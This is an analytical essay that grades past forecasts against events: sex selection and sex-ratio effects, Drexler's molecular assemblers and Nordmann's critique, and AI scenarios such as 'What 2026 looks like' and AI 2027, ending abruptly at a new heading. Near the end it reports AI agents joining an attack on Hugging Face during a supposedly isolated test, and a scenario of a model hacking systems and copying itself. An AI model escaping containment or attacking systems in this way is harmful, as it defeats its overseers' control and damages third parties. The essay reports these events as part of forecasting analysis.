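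About 90 per cent of Americans surveyed in the early 1990s opposed abortion as a way of choosing a child's sex. Americans were only a little more willing to consider easier methods. Dahl (2005), in *America*, reports a survey of 1,197 people aged 18 to 45 in which 8 per cent said they would use the technology then available before conception. If there were a pill, 18 per cent said they would take it and another 22 per cent were undecided. These answers can be doubted for the same reason as the surveys Etzioni used, but they suggest that even with a better method, the sex of most children would still be left to chance.

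Some American parents did choose sons. The Population Reference Bureau reports that among families of Chinese, Korean and Indian origin in the 2000 census, there were 117 boys per 100 girls after one daughter and 151 after two. White parents showed no such pattern. All these families lived under the same laws and could go to the same hospitals, so a stronger wish for sons is a more likely explanation for the gap than a difference in access to the tests.

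The idea behind Etzioni's forecast held up in South Korea, China and India, where many parents strongly preferred sons and, when they could choose, produced a surplus of boys of roughly the size he had described. But he had made the forecast about the United States, and it was still wrong there. Rinehart's forecast about abortion held up in the United States but failed in all three Asian countries. Westoff and Rindfuss's forecast of a temporary surplus is untested, because Americans never used any method widely enough to produce one.

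### How South Korea returned to normal

South Korea's ratio was still about 110 around 2000 and reached the normal range around 2007. The surplus of boys had lasted about twenty years, much longer than the few years in Westoff and Rindfuss's account, and its end did not result from couples choosing a girl after a boy.

In 1987 the government banned doctors from revealing the sex of a fetus, but the ratio kept rising for several years. In the 1990s the government began suspending doctors' licences and increased the penalties. The ratio started to fall soon afterwards, so stricter enforcement probably helped. Enforcement cannot be the whole explanation, because the ratio stayed normal after the Constitutional Court ruled against the ban in 2008 and struck down what was left of it in 2024.

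The wish for sons had also weakened. Nearly half of married women in a 1985 survey said they must have a son, but only about one in six said so in 2003. Woojin Chung and Monica Das Gupta (2007), in *The Decline of Son Preference in South Korea*, concluded that attitudes had changed throughout society, not only among people who had moved to cities or received more education. Parents with savings and pensions depended less on a son in old age, and more daughters had their own incomes.

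Rinehart had also mentioned that a shortage of women might make daughters more valuable and so bring the ratio back to normal. This is unlikely to be the main cause in South Korea, because when the ratio began to fall in the mid-1990s, the first boys of the surplus were only about ten years old, and no parents had yet seen them fail to find wives. Scarcity also does not reliably improve women's position. Discover points out that in some regions of China it led people to buy and sell women.

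### Crime and marriage where men outnumber women

Etzioni's forecasts about crime and marriage are untested in the United States because no surplus of men developed there. The best evidence comes from China, where Lena Edlund and colleagues (2013), in *Sex Ratios and Crime*, compared provincial crime rates from 1988 to 2004 as the ratio of men to women aged 16 to 25 changed. Where the number of men per woman rose by 1 per cent, crime rose by about 3.4 per cent. They estimated that the surplus of men could account for about a seventh of the increase in crime over the period.

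An effect of that size is about ten times what adding men would produce if men's behavior stayed the same. Either young men behaved worse when they had little chance of marrying, or provinces with more men differed in some other way that affected crime. The study adjusted for differences such as income, but it could not assign surplus men to provinces at random. Everyone in it was also born by 1988, so it largely predates the biggest surpluses.

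As the larger surpluses of boys reached adulthood, murder became rarer in both China and South Korea. China's official count of murders fell by more than half between 2000 and the late 2010s. This does not contradict Edlund and colleagues, since murder might have fallen even faster with a normal sex ratio. But a forecast of a crime wave based on the number of boys born in 1995 would have been wrong. The forecast of more crime has partly held up at best, because the surplus may have pushed crime upwards but other causes mattered more.

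Jean Drèze and Reetika Khera's *Crime, Gender, and Society in India* (2000) found a similar pattern much earlier. In the early 1980s, Indian districts with fewer women relative to men had more murders. Few parents had access to sex tests by then, so most of the shortage came from the neglect of girls. People in violent places may also value daughters less, so the shortage of women may not have caused the murders. Scientific American's *Fewer Men, More Crime* describes a rival theory among sociologists that a shortage of men can also disrupt a community.

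In the most alarming forecast, the political scientists Valerie Hudson and Andrea den Boer argued that China would have 30 million single men who would threaten world peace by 2020, according to Reason's *sexing babies* (2004). The number was reasonable, since China's 2020 census counted about 35 million more males than females. But the forecast of their effect failed, since China had fought no major war by then and there is little sign that its unmarried men shaped its foreign policy.

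Etzioni's forecast that more men would never marry is harder to judge. Poor men in the Chinese countryside have had great difficulty finding wives, which fits the forecast. But people of both sexes have been marrying later, or not at all, across East Asia, including in Japan, where the sex ratio at birth stayed normal. In *Too Many Men?*, Katherine Trent and Scott South (2011) combined census figures with a national survey of about 3,800 Chinese adults from 1999 and 2000. Women in places with more men were more likely to marry before 25, so a surplus of men seems to have made women marry earlier, whatever its effect on men.

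One of the largest reported effects was on saving. In *The Competitive Saving Motive* (2011), Shang-Jin Wei and Xiaobo Zhang found that Chinese families with a son saved more in places with a larger surplus of boys, apparently because a young man with a house had a better chance of marrying. They estimated that the surplus could explain about half of the rise in Chinese household saving between 1990 and 2007. Neither Etzioni nor the forecasters of the 1970s seem to have considered an effect on saving.

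## Molecular nanotechnology and the objection to "if and then" reasoning

Etzioni imagined parents choosing a child's sex at conception, and a cruder method arrived within twenty years. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler forecast the effects of machines that would build things atom by atom. Forty years later nobody has built one, so his forecasts about society remain untested.

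People also disagree about whether such forecasts are worth making. In 2007 the philosopher Alfred Nordmann argued that such discussions start from a remote possibility, come to treat it as likely, and draw attention away from existing problems.

### Assemblers, abundance and grey goo

Drexler called his machine an assembler. It would hold reactive molecules in exact positions and press them together so that they bonded where the designer wanted, whereas a chemist mixes huge numbers of molecules and relies on them to collide in useful ways. Foresight Institute's *Looking Forward* compares the assembler to an automated factory full of conveyor belts and robot arms, shrunk a million times and running a million times faster.

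Drexler's best evidence came from biology. Every living cell contains ribosomes, which build proteins by joining amino acids in the order that genetic instructions specify. He reasoned that engineers could design new proteins, use them to build better molecular machines, and eventually make assemblers from stronger materials. But *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes his statement that assemblers "will not be able to build everything that could exist".

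However, an assembler could build another assembler. In Drexler's example, a replicator copies itself in 1,000 seconds and every copy does the same. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there would be 2³⁶ machines, about 69 billion. If each contained a billion carbon atoms, together they would weigh little more than a milligram. After 138 doublings, or about 38 hours, they would outweigh the Earth. Drexler pointed out that they would run out of raw material long before that.

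He expected goods to become extremely cheap, because a factory that can copy itself costs very little to expand. He also warned that a replicator able to live on ordinary natural materials might spread faster than anyone could stop it, a scenario that became known as "grey goo". He thought the first country with assemblers could build weapons so quickly that its rivals would have little time to respond, which gave every country a reason to develop assemblers first.

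### How Drexler changed his forecast

In 2004, Drexler and Chris Phoenix published the paper "Safe Exponential Manufacturing". The Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) presented it as an answer to an "overactive fear of grey goo".

Drexler and Phoenix argued that manufacturers would have no reason to use free-moving replicators, because a desktop factory with its molecular machinery fixed in place would work better. Such a factory could make the parts for a second one, so production could still double repeatedly, but it could not move around, run on natural materials or evolve. Someone could still build a dangerous replicator deliberately, but this would be very difficult and of little use. They were more worried about the weapons that such factories could make.

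The forecasts of abundance and an arms race therefore survived, while the forecast of a runaway accident mostly did not. Nobody had built anything in the meantime, so the change came entirely from a different design on paper. It makes sense that the accident forecast was the one to change, because whether a machine can run out of control depends on details such as its fuel, whereas two quite different designs could both make goods cheap.

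This is encouraging because it shows that people can correct a conditional forecast before its condition comes true. But a government that had acted on the 1986 version would have spent money guarding against the wrong danger.

### What people have built

In 1989 researchers at IBM used the tip of a microscope to arrange 35 xenon atoms into the company's initials. Molecules that work as motors and switches have since been made, and three chemists shared the 2016 Nobel Prize for this work. In 2013 a team at the University of Manchester made a molecule that joined amino acids in a fixed order, somewhat as a ribosome does, but it could join only a few and took many hours. Biologists now routinely design new proteins, the first step in Drexler's plan.

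Nobody has made a machine that can build a wide range of products atom by atom, or an artificial assembler that can build a copy of itself. Most of what people now call nanotechnology consists of very small particles and new materials. *Explorative Nanophilosophy as Tecnoscienza* (Umbrello 2019) describes a field that began with the speculative vision of such machines and then moved away from it.

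Some advocates did give dates. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, where Phoenix was director of research, at one time thought molecular manufacturing would almost certainly arrive by 2025. It did not, so the forecasts of abundance, runaway replicators and an arms race remain untested.

Countries have shown little sign so far of racing to build the first assembler. The United States was spending about $1.4 billion a year on nanotechnology in 2007, but according to The New Atlantis' *Nanoethics as a Discipline?*, none of the federal research money had gone to the kind of machine Drexler described. This is weak evidence against his forecast, since a race may begin only when the goal looks close, just as no government tried to build an atomic bomb until physicists had discovered fission.

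### Nordmann's argument

*If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) is mainly about human enhancement, technology that would remove people's physical and mental limits, but it also discusses molecular manufacturing. Advocates of molecular manufacturing said that if it could arrive within 20 to 50 years, we needed to prepare for global abundance and reorganise our economies. Nordmann accepted that a plain conditional can be true and legitimate. He objected that the technology is introduced as a mere possibility but seems inevitable by the time the speaker reaches the consequence.

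His main argument can be set out like this:

1. People argue that if some technology became possible, a consequence would follow that we must prepare for now.
2. They have little evidence that the technology is likely, beyond the fact that no law of nature forbids it.
3. As they discuss the consequence, they stop asking about the technology and begin to treat both as likely.
4. Ethical concern is scarce, so any that they spend on this consequence is lost to developments already under way.
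5. Some of those developments need it more.
6. Therefore nobody should treat such discussions as foresight or spend scarce concern on them.

In *Mind the gap revisited*, Nordmann and Rip (2009) applied this objection to the ethics of nanotechnology, which by then had its own journal and more than a hundred papers and reports. They complained that ethicists wrote about implants that could read thoughts and paid much less attention to deep-brain stimulation, which doctors were already using to treat Parkinson's disease. Deep-brain stimulation can alter a patient's mood and even personality. They also noticed that the most visionary promoters of nanotechnology were the first to call for ethical debate, since seriously discussing a technology's dangers makes it look more credible.

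Nordmann used global warming as a contrast. In that debate, people had first asked whether the trend was real and then what might slow it down, and nobody was working out an ethics for life under water. So he was asking people to examine the "if" before discussing the "then".

He also argued that we cannot really imagine being something other than we are, so we have no standpoint from which to judge whether a radically altered humanity would be better off. We can compare single traits, such as a longer life or a better memory, but only by thinking of a person as a machine with adjustable parts.

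Even if this is right about enhancement, it hardly affects Drexler's forecasts, because people know what it is like when goods become cheaper or an enemy gets a new weapon. It may also be wrong about enhancement. Nordmann concedes in a note that someone might welcome a transformation because it would be a surprise, as falling in love is. If people can reasonably choose a change that they cannot picture, they can presumably discuss it too.

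### An extrapolation that Nordmann criticised

One of Nordmann's examples of the slide from "if" to "then" came from a 2006 workshop on connecting brains to computers. Paralysed patients could send 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, in 2006. According to the draft minutes, patients might communicate at about the speed of speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. Nordmann doubted that any trend led from these rates to the speed of speech.

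The minutes were more cautious than an extrapolation from the numbers. A twentyfold rise in four years means multiplying by about 2.1 every year. Speech runs at roughly 750 letters a minute, or 6,000 bits a minute at the same eight bits per letter, so steady growth would have reached the speed of speech in about 2013.

In 2023 two American teams reported implants that turned paralysed patients' attempts to speak into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, about half the normal speed of conversation. The forecast was right about the direction but too early about the date. Nordmann was right that this is not mind-reading, because the implants pick up the signals that would move the mouth and throat. But dismissing fast communication through an implant as an incredible future would have been a larger mistake than the one made at the workshop.

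### Whether abundance or an arms race would follow

Nordmann's critics and defenders often fail to distinguish three questions: whether the consequence would follow from the technology, whether the technology is likely, and whether studying the consequence is worth the effort. A person can answer "yes" to any one of these and "no" to the others.

One can examine whether assemblers would bring abundance without believing that anyone will build them. Manufacturing makes up about a tenth of American national income, so by the cost-share calculation that economists applied to atomic power, making the same goods for nothing would save the country about 10 per cent of its income. That gain would be very large, but it would not be abundance, because people would still have to pay for land, nursing and schools. The calculation leaves out things that nobody can make now, such as machines that repair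 damaged cells, and the gain could be far larger if assemblers made them.

The forecast of an arms race is better supported. The Soviet Union set up its crash programme to build an atomic bomb within two weeks of Hiroshima, and a government could plausibly react the same way to a rival's first assembler.

### How likely assemblers are

Nordmann and Rip distinguish what is physically possible from what engineers can do. A ribosome shows that a molecular machine can follow instructions, but it works in water, with soft materials, and makes only proteins, so it is not evidence that a desktop factory could make a laptop.

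Specialists disagreed about whether molecular assemblers were possible. The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control a reaction, and that the fingers would be too fat for the space and would stick to the atoms they held. Drexler replied that ribosomes build proteins without such fingers. Neither persuaded the other.

The physicist Richard Jones writes in *Against nanoethics*, a post on Soft Machines, that Nordmann wanted a scientific academy to report on whether molecular manufacturing was a real possibility. The National Research Council did more or less this in late 2006. According to The New Atlantis, the council's report found mostly "abstract models" and recommended experiments.

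That left the probability unknown rather than low. Nordmann criticised the philosopher Nick Bostrom for arguing that we should take a technology seriously because we cannot be sure it is impossible. But Nordmann tended to make the opposite mistake of calling something incredible for lack of evidence that it was likely. His examples included the idea that smarter machines might require changes to criminal law, which looked much more remote in 2007 than it does now. Critics of work on the dangers of advanced AI have since made a similar objection, which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) calls the "Distraction Argument".

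### Whether unlikely disasters deserve study

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008. She argued that if an outcome is bad enough, the benefits of preparing for it can outweigh the drawbacks even when it is very unlikely. She also argued that ethicists who refused to speculate would leave scientists without guidance and give up some of the most important questions in ethics. In her view, people should direct their effort to where it would do the most good, whether or not the topic is speculative.

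Some invented numbers illustrate this point. Suppose that a disaster would kill a billion people and that a year's study would remove 1% of the risk. Suppose also that a year spent making existing products safer would save 100 lives. If the chance of the disaster is one in 10,000, the study saves 1,000 lives on average, ten times as many as the safety work. If the chance is one in 100 million, the study saves a tenth of a life on average, and the safety work is far better.

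Roache is therefore right that a low probability alone does not justify ignoring something. But nobody in 1986 or 2007 could have said which of these two probabilities was closer to the truth for grey goo. There are also countless other unlikely disasters, and nobody can choose which to study by severity alone.

The case for planning early also depends on whether the planning can wait. Many steps separated pushing xenon atoms around from building an assembler, and outsiders would have been able to see most of them. A government could reasonably have paid a few people to watch for those steps and left the detailed planning until later. Waiting would be a worse idea if the technology could arrive suddenly, or if early choices about its design would be hard to reverse, as Collingridge feared.

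Armin Grunwald, who works on technology assessment in Germany, took a position between the two. He thought speculation has a place in thinking about future technology, as long as people make clear what kind of knowledge each part of it rests on. He also thought they should not call it applied ethics, because there is nothing yet to apply ethics to, and preferred the term "exploratory philosophy".

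Drexler's forecast of abundance can be sorted into four claims with different kinds of support. Biologists have observed ribosomes building proteins. Drexler calculated that machines made of stiffer materials could build other things, but nobody has demonstrated it. The claim that the products would be cheap is an assumption about costs, and the claim that their owners would let everyone share them is a guess about politics. Separating the claims this way makes readers much less likely to forget that the forecast is conditional.

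Urueña (2022) argues in *Responsibility through Anticipation?* that Nordmann took too narrow a view of how people use pictures of the future. They may use one as a prediction, a goal to plan towards, one possibility among several, or evidence about the hopes and interests of whoever promotes it. Nordmann's objection applies mainly to predictions, and he himself recommended studying why people promote particular visions.

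Urueña also extends the objection to quite plausible futures, arguing that it is a mistake to treat even these as settled. The energy consultant who wrongly assumed that 70 per cent of American electricity would be nuclear by 2000 was writing about a technology that already worked.

The two sides have since moved closer together. De Jong (2025), in *Ethics Readiness of Technology*, cites joint work by Nordmann and Grunwald and proposes that ethicists match their methods to how developed a technology is. Early on they would mostly examine the visions and the people behind them, then turn to detailed consequences as the technology matured. De Jong accepts that even an unlikely scenario may deserve serious thought if its possible impact is vast enough. This approach seems sensible, but studying who promotes assemblers and why would not have shown whether grey goo was a real danger. Phoenix and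 Drexler made progress on that question by working on the design.

### What nanotechnology research spent its effort on

Nordmann's fourth premise is partly a factual claim. If remote possibilities were using up scarce concern, work on nanotechnology's existing risks should have suffered.

The main existing risk was that very small particles might damage people's lungs or harm wildlife, and researchers had neglected it. The New Atlantis quotes Vicki Colvin, who ran a research centre at Rice University, as saying in 2002 that her team was "stunned" to find no toxicology studies of synthetic nanomaterials, in a field with more than 12,000 citations a year.

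But speculative ethics can hardly have caused the neglect, because there was very little of it then. Nordmann and Rip themselves recall that in 2003 a group at the University of Toronto complained of a shortage of serious work on the ethics of nanotechnology. Over the next few years, papers on both its ethics and its toxicology multiplied. By 2007 scientists had published dozens of toxicology studies, and fourteen leading researchers had proposed a fifteen-year programme in *Nature*.

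Policy also focused on nanoparticles. In 2007 The New Atlantis found a broad consensus forming on only one issue, the need to investigate how nanomaterials affect health and the environment. Berkeley already required companies to disclose their work with nanomaterials, and the US Environmental Protection Agency had decided that its pesticide rules could cover a washing machine that released silver ions. Meanwhile, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which was concerned about molecular manufacturing, consisted of two people.

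Safety research was still short of money. In 2006 the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, and the Royal Academy of Engineering said they were "seriously concerned at the lack of progress". Only about 3 per cent of the American nanotechnology budget went on health, safety and the environment, and nearly all the rest went on developing the technology. Two people worrying about assemblers did not affect how money was divided between safety research and new materials.

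Nordmann's claim is more plausible for professional ethicists, the small group he was mainly addressing. A philosopher who writes about immortality has less time for deep-brain stimulation. Congress also required some of its nanotechnology money to go towards studying concerns that included artificial intelligence "which exceeds human capacity". But ethicists also paid attention to the present. Ferrari (2010), in *Developments in the Debate on Nanoethics*, found that many authors approached the subject in terms of risks and benefits, and Shelley-Egan and De Jong (2025), in *From Nano to Quantum*, recall that health and safety were high on the early agenda. Nordmann and Rip gave examples of neglected topics but did not count the papers on each, so the size of the problem is unclear.

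Speculative fears may also increase the total attention people give to a technology's risks. In the spring of 2003 British newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about grey goo, or runaway replicators. That June the government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology. Their report the following year recommended that scientists fully assess the safety of nanoparticles before companies put them in products. The government might have commissioned the study anyway, but the scare probably helped draw attention to nanoparticles.

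## AI scenarios written since 2021, checked against events

Forecasts about artificial intelligence are easier to check than Drexler's, which nobody can score until someone builds an assembler. Several people have written year-by-year accounts of AI's near future, and some of those years have passed. The best known is *What 2026 looks like*, an essay that Daniel Kokotajlo posted in August 2021, when he worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. He foresaw most of the steps from that year's text-predicting programs to today's AI agents, and roughly when they would come. He also correctly predicted that very many people would use AI without any boom in economic growth. But he expected AI propaganda to help divide the internet into separate ideological territories by 2026, and that did not happen.

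### One year at a time

Kokotajlo first wrote down what he thought would happen in 2022. He then wrote 2023 as if all of it had happened, and continued this way to 2026. He wanted to avoid what most storytellers do, which is to choose an ending first and arrange events to reach it. Writing the details made it "painfully obvious how little I know about the future", and he expected events to depart from his story quickly.

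A scenario made of a long chain of claims will probably be wrong somewhere even if each claim is likely, so it is fairer to grade its forecasts one by one. But the forecasts are not independent, because an early mistake can cause mistakes about later years. For example, much of what Kokotajlo wrote about 2026 depends on his account of AI propaganda, which begins in 2024.

He started from GPT-3, a program OpenAI released in 2020 that predicted the next words of a text. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he had kept asking what the obvious next step was. Engineers could train a text-predicting program to hold a conversation, then train it to write notes to itself while it worked on a problem, and later connect several copies that checked one another's work. He called these arrangements "bureaucracies", and people now call them agent frameworks.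 He correctly predicted that by 2025 companies would care less about making models bigger than about letting them work for longer before answering.

### The grading of 2025

In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (February 2025), a reader graded the forecasts for 2022 to 2024 in Kokotajlo's essay. The reader judged 19 of the 35 forecasts right, nine ambiguous or partly right, and seven wrong. (The post gives totals of eight and six for the last two groups, but its yearly figures add up to nine and seven.) The share judged entirely right fell from seven of nine for 2022 to five of ten for 2023 and seven of sixteen for 2024.

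The share of correct forecasts therefore fell from 78 to 44 per cent in two years. The fall may have more to do with the subject of the forecasts than with how far ahead 2024 was, because the 2024 part of the essay contains most of the early forecasts about propaganda and censorship.

The grader spent about an hour on the scores and relied mostly on intuition. He changed several of them after showing them to Eli Lifland, who published a scenario with Kokotajlo two months later. He used the scale that Arb Research had used for the science fiction writers, from 0 for wrong to 2 for right. The post gives Kokotajlo an average of 1.43, although the yearly figures work out to 1.34. Isaac Asimov had averaged 0.82, but his predictions were for an average of 36 years ahead.

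Some of the grades are debatable. Kokotajlo wrote that nobody would train a substantially bigger model in 2024, and the grader thought this was one of his most impressive forecasts. Collier counted it against him because companies did train some bigger models that year, and Kokotajlo agreed with her. Both readings are reasonable, since he never said how much bigger a model had to be to count as "substantially" bigger.

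### Technical and social forecasts

The grader thought Kokotajlo's specific technical claims seemed more accurate than his claims about society. We can check this by sorting 23 of the essay's main forecasts, including those for 2025 and 2026, into technical and social ones. In the table, a forecast is technical if it concerns what AI systems can do, how engineers build them, or what it takes to train them. It is social if it concerns what people, companies, investors or governments do with AI or because of it.

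| Kind | Forecast, with the year Kokotajlo gave | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Large models trained as chatbots replace GPT-3 (2022) | Held up |
| Technical | The biggest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars and take a year to train (2023) | Partly held up |
| Technical | Self-driving cars still look a long way off (2023) | Partly held up |
| Technical | Nobody trains a substantially bigger model (2024) | Held up |
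| Technical | Models that write notes to themselves easily lose the thread (2024) | Partly held up |
| Technical | Letting models work longer matters more than size (2025) | Held up |
| Technical | AI plays the board game Diplomacy as well as experts (2025) | Partly held up (came in 2022) |
| Technical | Models act dangerously in some contrived tests but not in others (2025) | Held up |
| Technical | Engineers create agents by training models on games (2025–26) | Failed |
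| Technical | AI assistants do serious economic work (2026) | Held up |
| Technical | AI companions play video games with their users (2026) | Failed |
| Social | Excitement grows and investors fund many start-ups (2022–23) | Held up |
| Social | Revenue covers training costs within about a year (2023) | Held up |
| Social | Excitement fades and chatbots gain users more slowly (2024) | Failed |
| Social | The United States and China fight over chips with export controls and tariffs (2024) | Partly held up (began in 2022) |
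| Social | New factories ease the chip shortage (2024) | Failed |
| Social | AI boosts much of the political content Americans see online (2024) | Failed, as far as anyone can tell |
| Social | Companies train feeds and chatbots to change users' opinions (2024–26) | Failed, as far as anyone can tell |
| Social | Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots regularly (2026) | Held up |
| Social | AI has not sped up world economic growth (2026) | Held up |
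| Social | Investors pour money into AI and chips run short again (2026) | Held up |
| Social | Chatbots talk about having feelings, because users prefer it (2026) | Partly held up |
| Social | The internet divides into ideological territories (2026) | Failed |

Five of the 11 technical forecasts (45 per cent) and five of the 12 social ones (42 per cent) held up. But five social forecasts failed, compared with two technical ones.

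With so few forecasts, chance could easily produce that gap. The gap also depends on how one divides the essay into forecasts. Three of the five social failures come from one story about AI and political opinion, and if we count that story once, only three of ten social forecasts failed. The essay therefore only weakly supports Wise's finding that people predict the effects of technologies less accurately than the technologies themselves.

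Kokotajlo was good at predicting whether people would use AI and pay for it, and his errors there were mostly underestimates. He expected hundreds of millions of regular users by 2026, and there are more than a billion. He also expected growth to slow in 2024, but it did not. His forecasts about politics and public opinion were much worse, and there he greatly overestimated AI's effects.

Kokotajlo deserves some credit for predicting no boom in economic growth. He compared AI with the internet, which had not sped up world growth either. Most economists in 2021 would have predicted the same, but he thought AI might well transform the world by the end of the decade, and people who believe that are often tempted to expect large effects straight away.

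Kokotajlo was too optimistic about chip factories. The grader found that seven new plants had opened between 2022 and 2024, but only three seemed able to make chips useful for AI, and none the most advanced kind. Collier suggested that people who expect fast progress in AI tend to underestimate how long physical things take. Kokotajlo replied that he had also predicted no self-driving cars. That is not a very strong defence, because Waymo was already selling driverless taxi rides in Phoenix and San Francisco in 2023, so he seems to have been too pessimistic about cars.

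He was partly right about what chatbots would say about their feelings, though perhaps for the wrong reason. Companies did begin by training chatbots to deny having feelings, and some later allowed more open answers. He had expected competition for users to cause this, but Collier thinks the developers' convictions, especially at Anthropic, explain it better.

### Why the propaganda forecast failed

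In Kokotajlo's story, campaigns and governments use AI to learn which messages change people's opinions and then produce more of them. Platforms use similar methods to discourage views they dislike. People who object to one company's politics move to another's products, until the internet has four territories, run by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. He imagines Mormons building a "Christian Coalition" version with its own email, social network and payment system.

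He told Collier that he had "basically missed this". Many others missed it too, since even people sceptical about AI in 2021 worried about misinformation. He and Collier discussed several explanations, some more convincing than others.

One explanation is that he misjudged American politics. In 2021 many technology companies seemed to be on the left and were moderating what people could post, and he expected them to continue with better tools. He also assumed that Kamala Harris would win the presidency in 2024. Instead, such moderation became unfashionable, some companies moved towards Donald Trump and others tried to stay neutral. Elon Musk bought Twitter, but many left-wing users stayed. This explains rather well why the split he predicted did not happen, because customers have little reason to leave a company that is trying not to offend either side.

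The technology may also have been harder to build than he thought. To train a chatbot to change opinions, a company has to measure whether each user's opinions have changed, which could take months. Collier added that models trained on similar text, including Chinese models, tend to give similar answers to political questions, and that xAI had only limited success in making its chatbot Grok different. Kokotajlo was not persuaded by the Grok example, since a competent propagandist would tilt the answers only slightly.

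Collier reads the research as showing that people seldom change their core political beliefs. If that is true, even good propaganda might not achieve much, and the forecast could have been right about the amount of propaganda but wrong about its effect.

Kokotajlo had usually explained the apparent shortfall in AI propaganda by saying that governments, parties and companies were slower to exploit the technology than he had feared. By 2026 he was no longer sure, because the propaganda might exist without anyone having measured it. People who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results, and platforms don't share their data. He thought the effect could be as large as he had forecast, or close to nothing.

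Hidden propaganda could mean that forecasts about how much political content AI produces or promotes were more accurate than they appear. It would not make the forecast of a divided internet more accurate, because everyone would know if millions of conservatives had moved to their own email and payment systems. To test the forecasts about political content, researchers would need to spend months following people who use a particular feed or chatbot and comparing them with similar people who don't. Looking at the chatbot's answers would not be enough, because a slight tilt might affect people without being obvious in any one conversation.

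The political explanation seems the strongest for the part of the forecast that clearly failed. It also suggests why Kokotajlo forecast the technology more accurately. Each technical step he foresaw was a natural use of the one before, and several companies had good reasons to take it. His political forecast extended a trend in what technology executives found acceptable, and that trend reversed within a few years.

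### What *AI 2027* forecast for 2025

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and three colleagues published *AI 2027*, a second and much more detailed scenario. They again wrote one period at a time. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 people. The story follows an invented company, OpenBrain, which uses AI to speed up its own AI research.

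In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario. It found that the quantities it could measure had advanced at about 65 per cent of the forecast pace, while most of the descriptive forecasts were on schedule.

OpenAI's annualised revenue (what it would earn in a year at its current rate) reached about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. Its value reached $500 billion in October, four months later than in the scenario. The authors expected the best score on a test of software repairs to rise from 72 to 85 per cent by the middle of 2025, but it rose only to 74.5. Their estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research was also behind the forecast, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of the speed-up in early 2025.

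The figure of 65 per cent depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 measured forecasts were about computing power, which grew nearly as fast as expected, so averaging all 15 equally would have given 75 per cent. The scenario's authors chose the method that made them look worse. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an earlier check by a reader, put reality only about a month behind the scenario, but noted that the forecasts it checked were the easiest to verify.

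Some of the predictions were very easy. The authors admit that companies were already training models to follow written rules in the way they described when they published. They expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but estimate that the real lead was no more than two months. Very little in their account of 2025 concerned wider society, so a good score for that year is weak evidence about social forecasting.

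### *AI 2027* and the events of 2026

In the scenario, by the end of 2026 AI has taken some jobs and created others, China has begun to nationalise its AI research, and the Pentagon is giving OpenBrain more work.

The technical forecasts for 2026 have done well, and some now look cautious. In the scenario, AI helps OpenBrain improve its methods 50 per cent faster early in the year. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that AI coding had improved faster than they expected. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that Anthropic was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would have without AI, which is five months ahead of the scenario. Their calculation used an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

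METR thought Anthropic was progressing at about twice the historical rate, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Even with that uncertainty, the change since February is striking. In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's forecasting model gave less than a 4 per cent chance of such a speed-up by November. On this one measure, the story the group wrote in 2025 came closer than the model it later built to improve on that story.

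The scenario's forecast about games was also too cautious. It describes the AI of early 2026 as bad at long, simple tasks, such as finishing a video game it has not played before. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that a Claude model finished Pokémon Red in May, after months of play, and a newer one finished Pokémon FireRed in June in about 50 hours.

Revenue is ahead of the scenario too. In the spring, the blog Second Thoughts put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $60 billion, and Kokotajlo replied that revenue had overtaken the forecast. The blog's author pointed out that this was still low for systems with such high test scores, and suspected that businesses were struggling to fit AI into their work.

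The forecasts about governments look worse. In the scenario, China starts to nationalise its AI research in mid-2026, puts about half of its AI computing power under one group of researchers, and builds them a secure site at the country's largest nuclear power station. There is no public sign of this. China's best models still come from separate companies, such as Moonshot and Alibaba, which have kept up with American companies better than the authors expected. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, December 2026) put the best Chinese model about three months behind the best public American ones, whereas the scenario has a gap of about six months. The authors seem to have assumed that Chinese companies would need the state's help to stay close.

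The forecast of more military work was reasonable, since the Pentagon had signed contracts with several AI companies in 2025. But it did not include a public fight between the Pentagon and Anthropic, one of the leading companies. Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. An appeals court sided with the Pentagon in September, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026).

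The scenario also contains no break-in by AI agents in 2026. Its safety researchers discover in January 2027 that a model might be able to hack into other computers and copy itself. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, August 2026) describes how about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 during what was meant to be an isolated test. The scenario included the right kind of danger but placed it later.

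The forecast that AI would take some jobs and create others is hard to grade because it would be true at almost any level of unemployment. The forecast that many people would fear for their jobs is clearer, and it held up. Fortune (2026) reported in February that one essay warning of mass job losses had been viewed 85 million times. Another, by the financial newsletter Citrini Research, unsettled investors with a scenario in which unemployment rose above 10 per cent and share prices fell by 38 per cent. These essays are evidence of fear, but weak evidence of how many people had lost work to AI.

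### A survey of 421 forecasters

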